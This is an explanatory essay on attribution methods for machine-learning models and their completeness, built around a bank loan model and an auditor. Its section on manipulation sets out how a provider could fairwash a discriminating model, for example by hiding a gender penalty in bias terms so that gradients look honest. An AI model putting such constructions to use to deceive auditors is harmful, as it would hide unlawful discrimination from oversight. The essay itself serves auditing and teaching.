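# Complete explanations of machine-learning models, and whether a manipulated explanation can be detected

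## How explanations are produced and used to check models

A bank uses a machine-learning model to decide who gets a loan. The model must not use the applicant's gender, and an auditor has to check whether it does. The auditor can seldom tell by reading the model itself, since a large model is a mass of unlabelled numbers. So the auditor uses an explanation method, a procedure that takes a model and an input (here, one applicant's record) and returns an account of why the model gave its output. The study of such procedures is called explainable AI. Developers also use them to find faults in their own models. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bank could offer an explanation as evidence that it did not refuse a loan on illegal grounds, and that the law may sometimes require one.

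Decisions alone don't show whether a model treats men and women differently. Approval rates can differ because the two groups' incomes differ, and they can match even when the model treats the groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two applicants who are identical except for their protected group. Both get the loan, so the decisions don't reveal that the model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more generously for the other.

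A high accuracy score can conceal a fault in a model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. An explanation of one prediction showed that the important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Nobody had tried to hide this fault, but it was the explanation that revealed it, not the accuracy score. The auditor at the bank hopes explanations will reveal similar faults.

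Anders and colleagues use a version of the bank's model that is small enough to work through by hand. It has two features: gender, coded +1 for men and -1 for women, and income, rescaled to be of roughly the same size. The score is

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

Suppose the bank lends whenever the score is above zero, and a woman has an income of 2 on this scale. Her score is -0.9 + 0.2 = -0.7, so the bank refuses her. A man with the same income scores 1.1 and gets the loan. This model discriminates by sex, so a useful explanation method should show it.

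### What each method takes in and returns

Most of the methods below return an attribution for each input feature, a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. Some methods require access to the model's internals, while others only require running the model on inputs and recording its outputs.

For a given model and input, the **gradient** is the rate at which the output would change if each feature moved by a tiny amount. For the bank's model, it is 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income for every applicant. In a more complicated model, it varies from input to input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, where it picks out the pixels that need the least change to move the score the most. Those pixels often lie on the object in the picture. They used the pixels to locate objects, with a network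 trained only on whole-image labels, and got 46.4% of test cases wrong. The winner of that year's competition, whose system was trained to locate objects, got 29.9% wrong.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, which turns a rate of change into a contribution. The refused applicant gets -0.9 for gender and +0.2 for income, which add up to her score of -0.7. The contributions are exact for linear models like this one. For other models they can be badly wrong, because the gradient describes the model only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example in which the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature's contribution is zero, although only that feature changed the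 output.

**Integrated Gradients.** This is their repair. It needs one more ingredient, a baseline: a reference input against which to compare the output, such as a black image or a record of all zeros. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

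(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the flat example the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and the feature gets its full credit of 1. The attributions always add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice the integral becomes a sum over some 20 to 300 points, each needing a call to the network.

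The explanation depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of all zeros, the refused applicant gets -0.9 for gender and +0.2 for income, as before. If the baseline is a man with her income, she gets -1.8 for gender and 0 for income, because she differs from him only in gender.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts. It needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as a post with some words deleted or an image with some patches greyed out, and collects the model's output on each. Then it fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and returns the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a model made of 1,000 decision trees,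 which took under three seconds on a laptop. The bank's model is itself linear, so the fit would immediately show that it uses gender.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It starts with the average output over all applicants, fills in this applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women and the average income is 1, so that the average score is 0.1. The refused applicant then gets -0.9 for gender and +0.1 for income, which takes the score from 0.1 down to -0.7. Exact SHAP values require an output for every subset of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,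 report that this becomes infeasible beyond about 20 features, so practical versions use sampling. Most models also cannot process a record with gaps, so the features not yet filled in need substitute values. A common shortcut is to take these from other records, as if the features were independent.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** A neural network computes its output in layers, each feeding the next. The method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) works backwards through these layers. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, typically in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats the division until it reaches the input features. The total stays the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues define the method by this constraint rather than by a single formula,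 so several ways of dividing the score qualify. Unlike LIME, the method requires access to the network's weights and internal activity.

A **surrogate** is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. It usually describes the whole model rather than a single decision. The standard measure of its quality is fidelity, which *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) defines as the share of cases in which the surrogate and the model give the same answer. For the bank, the rule "lend to men, refuse women" ignores income but still has a fidelity of 100% if all incomes are above 0 and below 9.

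**Counterfactual explanations** state which changes to the input would have changed the decision. They contain no attributions. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. The bank could truthfully tell the refused applicant that it would have lent to her if she had been a man, or that it would have done so if her income had been just above 9. Only the first statement would interest the auditor, because it shows that the decision depended on her sex.

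### Real records and the inputs between them

Suppose the bank adds a third feature, the tax each applicant paid. Anders and colleagues assume a flat rate, so tax is always 0.4 times income. The model can accept any combination of income and tax, but real applicants all fall on a single straight line when income is plotted against tax. That line is a simple case of a data manifold, the small region of possible inputs that contains the realistic ones. A record with an income of 2 and a tax payment of 0 is an off-data input. The model will still score it, even though no such person will ever apply.

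The same is roughly true of images. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Anders and colleagues assume this about the data, and they expect it to hold across a wide range of machine-learning tasks.

The manifold matters here because explanation methods keep leaving it. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP change one feature while holding another fixed, so they query the model on people whose tax does not match their income. Sarpong and Commey give the example of two features that are always equal. A method that switches off only one of them is querying the model on a case that cannot occur. The gradient for income has the same problem, since it measures what would happen if income rose while tax stayed the same. The straight path of Integrated Gradients, starting from all zeros, also passes through applicants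 whose gender is -0.5.

Ordinary testing runs the model only on real records, so it shows only what the model does on the line. Two models can therefore agree on every applicant the bank will ever see and still get different explanations, because the explanations depend partly on what the models do off the line. This can happen by chance during training, or someone can cause it on purpose.

### Where manipulation can enter

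In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) follow an explanation from the training data to the finished report and look for points where someone could interfere. They call whoever supplies the explanation the provider, here the bank, and whoever checks it the auditor. The provider can alter one of three things without changing the decisions.

The first is the model, which the bank can replace with another that treats real applicants the same way but produces more innocent-looking explanations. Tampering with the training data also belongs here when it works by changing the trained model.

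The provider can instead leave the model alone and alter the input. Goethals and colleagues cite work on images in which nearly invisible changes drastically altered the explanation but not the classifier's output. This is probably less of a worry for loans because, as they note, a change is harder to hide in a record with only a few entries.

Finally, the provider can manipulate the report it hands over, even when the model and the input are genuine. It can switch explanation methods, adjust the settings, or rerun the method until it gets an explanation it likes, or it can make one up. This takes the least authority, since whoever supplies the explanations may have no power to change the model. The best-known motive for all three kinds of manipulation is fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair through its explanations. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced this as a risk in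 machine learning.

A wrong or surprising explanation does not by itself show that anybody did any of this. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two honest runs on the same applicant can produce different weights, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty. Honest methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods put the features in the same order.)

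Some of that disagreement involves no error, because two explanations can each be correct for a different baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes half of the output to each feature when the baseline is (0, 0), but all of it to the second feature when the baseline is (1, 0).

An explanation is manipulated when someone has arranged it to differ from what an honest application of the method to an honest model would show. Goethals and colleagues distinguish manipulation from error by whether the provider acts knowingly. A provider who picks an unhelpful explanation because he misjudged what the applicant needed has made a mistake, while one who picks it because it serves his own interests is manipulating, even if the explanation is technically correct. This distinction is sensible but hard for an auditor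 to apply, because the auditor receives the explanation and not the reasons for choosing it. Auditors will accuse honest banks if they treat every oddity as fraud, and will miss dishonest ones if they dismiss every oddity as noise.

Before relying on an explanation, an auditor needs to know whether it accounts for everything the model does and whether the auditor could tell if someone had manipulated it.

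## What it means for an explanation to be complete, and what an incomplete one hides

An attribution method divides a model's output among the input features, so the obvious check is to add up the shares and see whether they come to the whole. People who share the cost of a project do the same with their bills. An explanation that passes this check has the property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For a model F, an input x, a baseline x′ and attributions a₁ to aₙ, it requires that

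a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

We call this property sum completeness because "completeness" also has wider meanings. Integrated Gradients has it because its attributions divide the total change in output among the features. As the features change along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient at each point gives each feature's share of the change in output. Adding up one feature's shares over the whole line gives its attribution, and adding up all the attributions gives the total change, F(x) − F(x′). This holds as long as the output has no jumps and the gradient exists almost everywhere, which is true of most neural networks.

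Without sum completeness, an auditor can learn little more from attributions than how the features rank. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to an attribution's magnitude and sign. If the attributions add up to the change in the model's score from the baseline, then -0.9 for gender means that gender lowered the score by 0.9 relative to the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) calls this a complete accounting of the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a number, as an insurer does when a model sets premiums.

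Suppose the insurer charges a customer 300 more than the baseline premium, and the attributions add up to 180. The other 120 is the completeness gap:

completeness gap = F(x) − F(x′) − (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

A gap shows that something moved the output and the explanation gave it no credit, but doesn't identify what it was. Gradient times input can leave a gap as large as the entire change in the output, as in the earlier one-feature example with the flat stretch.

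Small gaps can be harmless. In practice, Integrated Gradients averages over a finite number of points, so its sum is usually slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues generally got within 5% using at most a few hundred points, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum every time and use more points if the gap is too large.

### The same property in other methods

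Lundberg and Lee call SHAP's version of the property local accuracy. Instead of the output at one baseline input, SHAP uses the average output, φ₀, and its attributions φ₁ to φₙ satisfy

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ

For the refused applicant, this is -0.7 = 0.1 - 0.9 + 0.1. The attributions of layer-wise relevance propagation add up to the output score itself, without subtracting a baseline. DeepLIFT is a similar method that compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. Its attributions follow the original formula, with the reference input as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's attributions need not add up to the output with the rule-of-thumb settings it uses.

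The sum is a better check on some methods than on others. With Integrated Gradients, a correct total is evidence that the software used enough points. Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, estimates the attributions by a regression on sampled subsets of the features. As Sarpong and Commey explain, it constrains the attributions to add up to the correct total. They therefore add up even when the sample was too small to get the individual values right, so an auditor can't use the sum to check those values.

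### Recovering the output from the explanation

Sum completeness only makes sense for explanations made of numbers that one can add. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give a wider definition. They write S(x) for a saliency map, which is a list of attributions with one number per feature. The map is complete if there is a function φ such that

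φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for every model f and every input x

This wider property, recoverability, means that anyone who has the explanation and the input can work out the output without running the model. The same function φ must work for every model. If we could choose φ after seeing the model, we could set φ to the model itself and ignore the explanation, so every explanation would count as complete.

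For layer-wise relevance propagation, φ adds up the attributions. For SHAP, it also adds the average output, so the provider has to report that number. Integrated Gradients needs a similar supplement, because its attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Adding 5 points to every applicant's score would leave these attributions unchanged, since the 5 points cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret allow for this with a second version of the definition, in which φ also receives the baseline and its saliency map and has to return this difference. An auditor can recover f(x) by also asking for the output at the baseline.

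Suppose two models get the same explanation at x. The function φ then receives the same explanation and the same x in both cases, so it returns the same number. That number is each model's output at x, so the two outputs must be equal. This makes recoverability useful against fairwashing. If a discriminating model refuses a woman whom an honest model would accept, their explanations for her must differ, provided both explanations are genuine.

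Two models can have the same output at x but different explanations, and often they should. For example, the models score = 0.1 × income and score = 0.2 × gender (with men coded as 1) both give 0.2 to a man with an income of 2. Gradient times input attributes the first score entirely to income and the second entirely to gender. Each explanation sums to its model's output and correctly identifies the feature that model used.

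Explanations can differ even when two models agree on every possible input. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that compute the same function in different ways, and found that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation gave them different attributions. These methods work through the layers one by one, so their results can depend on the network's structure. Integrated Gradients depends only on the function, so it gave both networks the same attributions.

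In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) produced a similar effect by changing how pictures are stored. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they made a second version by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the change. The two networks gave the same answers, with 98.3% accuracy, and had the same gradients. But gradient times input explained them differently because the input values had changed. So did Integrated Gradients with an all-zeros baseline. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the same explanation for both networks, because the baseline shifted by the same amount as the pictures.

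An auditor who sees two different explanations can't conclude that the models decide differently. Equal explanations imply equal outputs, but only if the explanation method is recoverable, which the plain gradient is not.

### A discriminating model with an honest model's gradients

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring rule with

f = 0.1 × income + 2 × clip(gender, -0.5, 0.5)

The clip function leaves any value between -0.5 and 0.5 as it is, and moves any other value to the nearer limit. Gender is +1 or -1 for every real applicant, so clip turns it into +0.5 or -0.5. Men therefore get 1 point added to their score and women lose 1 point. An honest model for comparison is

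h = 0.1 × income

At an income of 2, f gives a man 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and a woman 0.2 - 1 = -0.8, so it accepts him and refuses her. The honest model gives both 0.2 and accepts both.

The gradient doesn't show any of this because it measures the effect of moving gender by a tiny amount from +1 or -1, where clip is flat. For example, moving gender from 1 to 0.99 leaves the clipped value at 0.5. So the gradient of f is 0 for gender and 0.1 for income at every real applicant. The gradient of h is the same, so an auditor couldn't tell the two models apart even with the gradients for every customer the bank has ever had. The table gives the attributions from three methods for applicants with an income of 2, in the order gender, income. The baseline is all zeros, where both models output 0.

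| | f, man | f, woman | h, either sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.2 | -0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |
| Gap left by gradient times input | 1.0 | -1.0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0, 0.2 | -1.0, 0.2 | 0, 0.2 |

Gradient times input also gives gender an attribution of 0, but an auditor can compare the sum of its attributions with the score. The man's attributions add up to 0.2, while his score is 1.2. The gap of 1.0 is exactly the bonus he gets for being a man. An auditor couldn't tell that from one gap, but computing the gap for many applicants would give +1.0 for every man and -1.0 for every woman, which would make the link to gender easy to see.

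Integrated Gradients finds the cause directly. For the man, the path takes gender from 0 to 1. Over the first half, clip is not yet flat and the gradient for gender is 2. Over the second half it is 0. The average is 1 and gender has travelled a distance of 1, so gender gets exactly 1.0. Income gets 0.2, and the two add up to 1.2. (A computer that averages the gradient at 25 evenly spaced points gets 0.96 for gender and leaves a gap of 0.04. More points would close that gap, whereas no amount of computing closes the gap that gradient times input leaves.)

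Integrated Gradients' credit for gender comes entirely from hypothetical applicants whose gender lies between 0 and 0.5, and no such people exist. A gradient-based method can show that gender matters here only by leaving the data manifold, which is usually a weakness in an explanation method. SHAP compares men with women, so it doesn't need these intermediate values. For the same population as before, half women and with an average income of 1, it gives the man 1.0 for gender and 0.1 for income, on top of an average output of 0.1.

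### Why gradients ignore bias terms

Close to any real man, the clip model f equals 0.1 × income + 1, and close to any real woman it equals 0.1 × income - 1. The model is linear with the same weights in both places, so the discrimination is entirely in the constants. The gradient doesn't show it because the gradient of a constant is zero.

Neural networks are full of such constants. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant known as the bias term (which has nothing to do with bias in the sense of prejudice), and passes the result through a simple function. The most common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a small network of this type,

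f(x) = w₁ × ReLU(w₀ × x + b₀) + b₁

Somebody could change b₁ by any amount, and b₀ by a small amount, without changing the gradient at x. The bank could likewise replace the 2 in front of clip with 20. The man's score would rise to 10.2 and the woman's would fall to -9.8. The gradient with respect to gender would still be 0 for every real applicant.

An explanation of a linear model can report the constant next to the weights. That doesn't work for a network, because which units are active depends on the input, so the constants add up to different totals for different inputs. They are also too large to neglect. Many networks rescale the values between layers using stored averages, which also act as bias terms, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit bias terms.

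### No saliency map can have both properties

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no list of attributions can fix the gradient's incompleteness while keeping a desirable property that the gradient has.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the output is w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Since the model applies the same rule to every input in a region, it seems natural to want one explanation per region. Srinivas and Fleuret call this property weak dependence, meaning that the saliency map depends only on the region's w and b and so is the same for every input there. The gradient satisfies weak dependence because it equals w. They show that no saliency map can satisfy both weak dependence and recoverability for piecewise-linear models in general.

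The proof uses the fact that, with D features, the rule in a region consists of D + 1 numbers (the D weights and the constant), while a saliency map contains only D. Two different rules must therefore lead to the same map. By weak dependence, that map is the same for every x in the region. If the output were recoverable, φ would have to return the outputs of both rules at every point there, which is possible only if the rules are identical. In the region that contains the real men, for example, f and h have different rules but the same map. Their rules share the weights 0 and 0.1, but the constant is 1 for f and 0 for h.

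The counting step needs an assumption that Srinivas and Fleuret don't state, for example that the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant. Without it, one could pack D + 1 numbers into D numbers by interleaving their digits. An explanation encoded this way would be too hard to read to be useful, so the gap hardly weakens the result in practice.

The definition with a baseline has the same problem, with two exceptions. A network without bias terms has no constants to lose. And if the input and the baseline lie in the same region, subtracting their outputs cancels the constant. In the clip model, this happens when both are men. Sarpong and Commey also cite a separate theorem, by Bilodeau and colleagues, that no attribution method can combine certain desirable properties.

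Integrated Gradients adds up, so it has to give up weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret show what this looks like with a function of two features that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, equals 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and is 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0). They compute Integrated Gradients at three points that all fall under the rule 3x₁ + x₂:

| Input | Output | Attributions (x₁, x₂) |
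|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 16 | (10, 6) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (4, 4) |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | (2.5, 3.5) |

The first feature appears more important at the first point, equally important at the second and less important at the third. Yet at all three points, a small change in x₁ moves the output three times as much as the same change in x₂. The attributions vary because the path from the baseline starts where the other rule applies. Up to (1, 1), the first feature accumulates an attribution of 1 and the second an attribution of 3. After that, the first feature's attribution grows three times as fast as the second's, so the two are equal at (2, 2) and the first is larger beyond it.

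Srinivas and Fleuret call these attributions counter-intuitive, and they are if read as a description of the rule that applies at the input. But Integrated Gradients explains how the output changed from its baseline value to its present one, so the first part of the path counts as much as the rest. In the clip model, gender receives its attribution of 1.0 in that first part. A method that described only the rule at the man's own record would give gender a weight of 0 and miss the discrimination. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore prefer the complete explanation, while an applicant who wants to know which small change would help her most should look at the gradient.

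### Full-gradients

The proof assumes that the explanation has only one number per feature. Srinivas and Fleuret escape it by adding one number for each bias term in the network. They call the result full-gradients. For a ReLU network with bias terms b, it rests on the identity

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first part is the sum of the gradient-times-input values. The second part multiplies each bias term by the rate at which the output would change if that term changed, and adds up the products. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, the second part is zero and the gradient-times-input values alone add up to the output.

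To apply the formula to the bank, write the clip function with two ReLUs:

f = 0.1 × income + 2 × ReLU(gender + 0.5) - 2 × ReLU(gender - 0.5) - 1

The bias terms are 0.5, -0.5 and -1. For the man, both ReLUs are active, so the output changes at the rates 2, -2 and 1 when these terms change. The products are 1, 1 and -1, which add up to 1. For the woman, both ReLUs return 0, and only the last term counts, so the sum is -1. At an income of 2 the decompositions are

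man: 1.2 = 0.2 + 1.0

woman: -0.8 = 0.2 - 1.0

The bias part equals the completeness gap left by gradient times input. Full-gradients are recoverable because their terms add up to the output. They are also constant within each region, apart from the final multiplication by x. The honest model has no bias terms, so its full-gradients differ from those of f for every real applicant.

They do not, however, give gender an attribution. They attribute 1.0 to some constants inside the network, and the auditor still has to find out why those constants count for men and not for women. That is easy here, because the two ReLUs receive nothing but gender. In a large network a unit may combine thousands of features. The split among the constants also depends on how somebody wrote the network. One can build the same f as

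0.1 × income + 1 - 2 × ReLU(0.5 - gender) + 2 × ReLU(-0.5 - gender)

and then the man's entire bias part comes from the constant 1, since both ReLUs return 0 for him. The total is again 1.0. An auditor can rely on the total, but should be careful about reading much into the parts.

The same difference appears in the one-feature example with the flat stretch. Integrated Gradients gives the feature all the credit, while full-gradients give the feature a credit of 0 and one of the constants a credit of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret see this as an advantage, because the full-gradients result doesn't depend on a choice of baseline. For the bank's auditor it is a drawback, because the law concerns features like gender, not constants.

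For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the numbers into a single picture, which they call FullGrad. They tested it on a standard image classifier by blacking out the pixels each method ranked least important. FullGrad's choices changed the output less than those of four other methods, including Integrated Gradients. In a second test, they removed the pixels each method ranked highest and trained a new classifier on the damaged pictures. Accuracy fell most with FullGrad's choices. These results support the ranking of pixels but not completeness, because the picture is a saliency map and the impossibility result applies to it. To draw it, they take absolute values, which removes the signs that separate a bonus from a penalty in the bank's case. They then rescale the values, and after these two steps the values no longer add up to the model's output.

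### Randomising the model to test the method

The gradient misses constants, but it depends on the weights. Some methods produce nearly the same explanation whatever the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights in the top layer of a trained image classifier with random numbers and computing the explanation again. They then randomized each lower layer in turn, recomputing the explanation each time, until nothing the network had learned was left. A network with random weights gives quite different outputs, so a recoverable explanation has to change with them.

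The gradient changed substantially, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad areas of the image. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed, and neither did its combination with GradCAM. Adebayo and colleagues compare methods like these last two to an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using any model. An edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation because the outlines often belong to the object the model recognised.

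In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network could only memorise the labels, so it got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. The explanations from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a trained network, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the explanations from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. Both methods multiply by the input, which carries over the shape of the picture. But when they ranked the pixels by signed attribution, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Much of the similarity remained when they ignored the signs.

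This is not evidence against the completeness of Integrated Gradients, because the attributions for a random network also add up to that network's random output. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every explanation to run from -1 to 1, so the pictures can't show this. They acknowledge that a viewer usually can't see whether attributions add up. An auditor should therefore ask for the signed numbers and their total, not just a heatmap.

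A method that fails the randomisation test is unfit for checking models, but passing the test doesn't make a method complete. The gradient passed, yet it can't distinguish the clip model from the honest one. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that it would fail a narrower version of the test that randomises only a network's final bias term, because the output would change and the gradient would not.

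### Other uses of the word

"Complete" also has senses unrelated to whether an explanation adds up. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) calls a method complete if it gives a usable result for every possible input. SHAP failed this test on a harmless Android app, where it returned only zeros, apparently because none of the altered copies changed the model's verdict. Researchers who study the insides of language models ask whether a set of components accounts for the whole of some behaviour. In *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), an explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. A list of every operation and parameter in a network would be perfectly complete by this standard, though nobody could read it. The Integrated Gradients of one man with an income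 of 2 would be far from complete, because they account for his score but not for what the model does with anyone else.

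## Why a complete explanation can still mislead

With D features, an explanation consists of D numbers, and sum completeness fixes only their total. Anyone who knows the total can choose D − 1 of the numbers freely and set the last one to match it. The refused applicant at the bank scores -0.7 against a baseline of all zeros, and Integrated Gradients gives her -0.9 for gender and +0.2 for income. An explanation with +5 for gender and -5.7 for income has the same total. So does one with 0 for gender and -0.7 for income, which would make it look as if gender played no part in the refusal.

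A genuine explanation method has further rules that determine the split, but these rules differ between methods. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features, Integrated Gradients split the output evenly from a baseline of (0, 0) because its path raises both features together. If the path raised the first feature to 1 before changing the second, the output would stay at 0 until the second feature started to change, so the second would get all the credit. The attributions add up to 1 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as the reference, the path and the way inputs are altered, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

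### Three models with one feature

A complete explanation can mislead even for a model with one feature, where D − 1 is zero and completeness determines the only attribution. Three such models illustrate this, each with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A is the line y = x. Model B rises to 3 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 2 at x = 2. Model C rises to 1 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 0 at x = 2.

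| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Output at 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | -0.5 |
| Attribution at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient at 2 | 1 | -1 | -1 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, which is correct for both because the feature did move the output from 0 to 2. But suppose the feature is income and the output is a credit score. Earning a little more would improve a customer's score under model A and worsen it under model B, even though the explanation is the same for both.

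Model C is worse for an auditor because an attribution of 0 looks like evidence that the model ignores the feature, yet moving the feature slightly from 2 changes the output. The attribution is correct for Integrated Gradients, since the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and -1 along the second, which averages to 0. Every other complete method must also return 0.

### The impossibility theorem

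In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that the problem extends to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the sum property, with the average output as the starting point if the baseline is a distribution of inputs. A method is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of two simpler ones, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The model itself need not be linear.

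The theorem concerns what an auditor can infer from the attributions. Suppose the auditor wants to decide between two claims about how a model behaves near an input, such as that a slightly higher income raises the score or that it lowers it. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the attributions to pick one of the claims. Its sensitivity is the probability that it picks "lowers" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it picks "raises" when that is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models for which the claim holds.

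Someone who ignores the explanation and answers "lowers" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%. The two add up to 100% at any guessing rate. The theorem is that no test based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

The attribution is 2 for both model A and model B, so a test given only the attribution must answer "lowers" with the same probability q for both. That answer is right for model B, so the sensitivity is at most q. It is wrong for model A, so the specificity is at most 1 − q. Sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1.

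To extend this to many features, we need a pair like A and B for any number of them. Take a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, g₁(x₁) + … + g_D(x_D). Linearity allows us to explain each term separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a term's whole contribution to the only feature in it, so completeness leaves one possible value:

attribution of feature i = gᵢ(xᵢ) − average of gᵢ over the baseline

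The function gᵢ can have any shape near xᵢ, whether rising, falling or flat, because we can raise or lower it elsewhere until its average is what the desired attribution requires. The same attributions can therefore accompany any behaviour near the input.

This construction requires a baseline with some weight away from the input, because otherwise there is nowhere to make the adjustment. If the baseline for the input 2 were 1.9 instead of 0, model A would get an attribution of 0.1 and model B would get -0.1, so the auditor could tell them apart. The model class must also be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues call such classes moderately rich, and neural networks easily qualify.

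The theorem applies to practical questions, such as which change would get the applicant a better result (recourse). It also applies to whether the model relies on a feature it should ignore, which is what the bank's auditor wants to know about gender.

### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues instead recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that test it. For the three models above, one more run each is enough. With the feature at 2.5, models A, B and C output 2.5, 1.5 and -0.5, so raising the feature increases the output of A and decreases the output of B and C.

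A test needs many sampled points when there are more features and the model's output may rise and fall several times near the input. Evaluating those points takes little time for a loan model that scores an applicant in a fraction of a millisecond, but it could be a burden for a very large network. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that direct evaluation can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods once the task is defined.

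### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't imply that SHAP or Integrated Gradients usually do no better than guessing on models trained in good faith, and a model like C may be rare in practice. But a provider who has a motive to deceive and can alter the model can search for the worst case.

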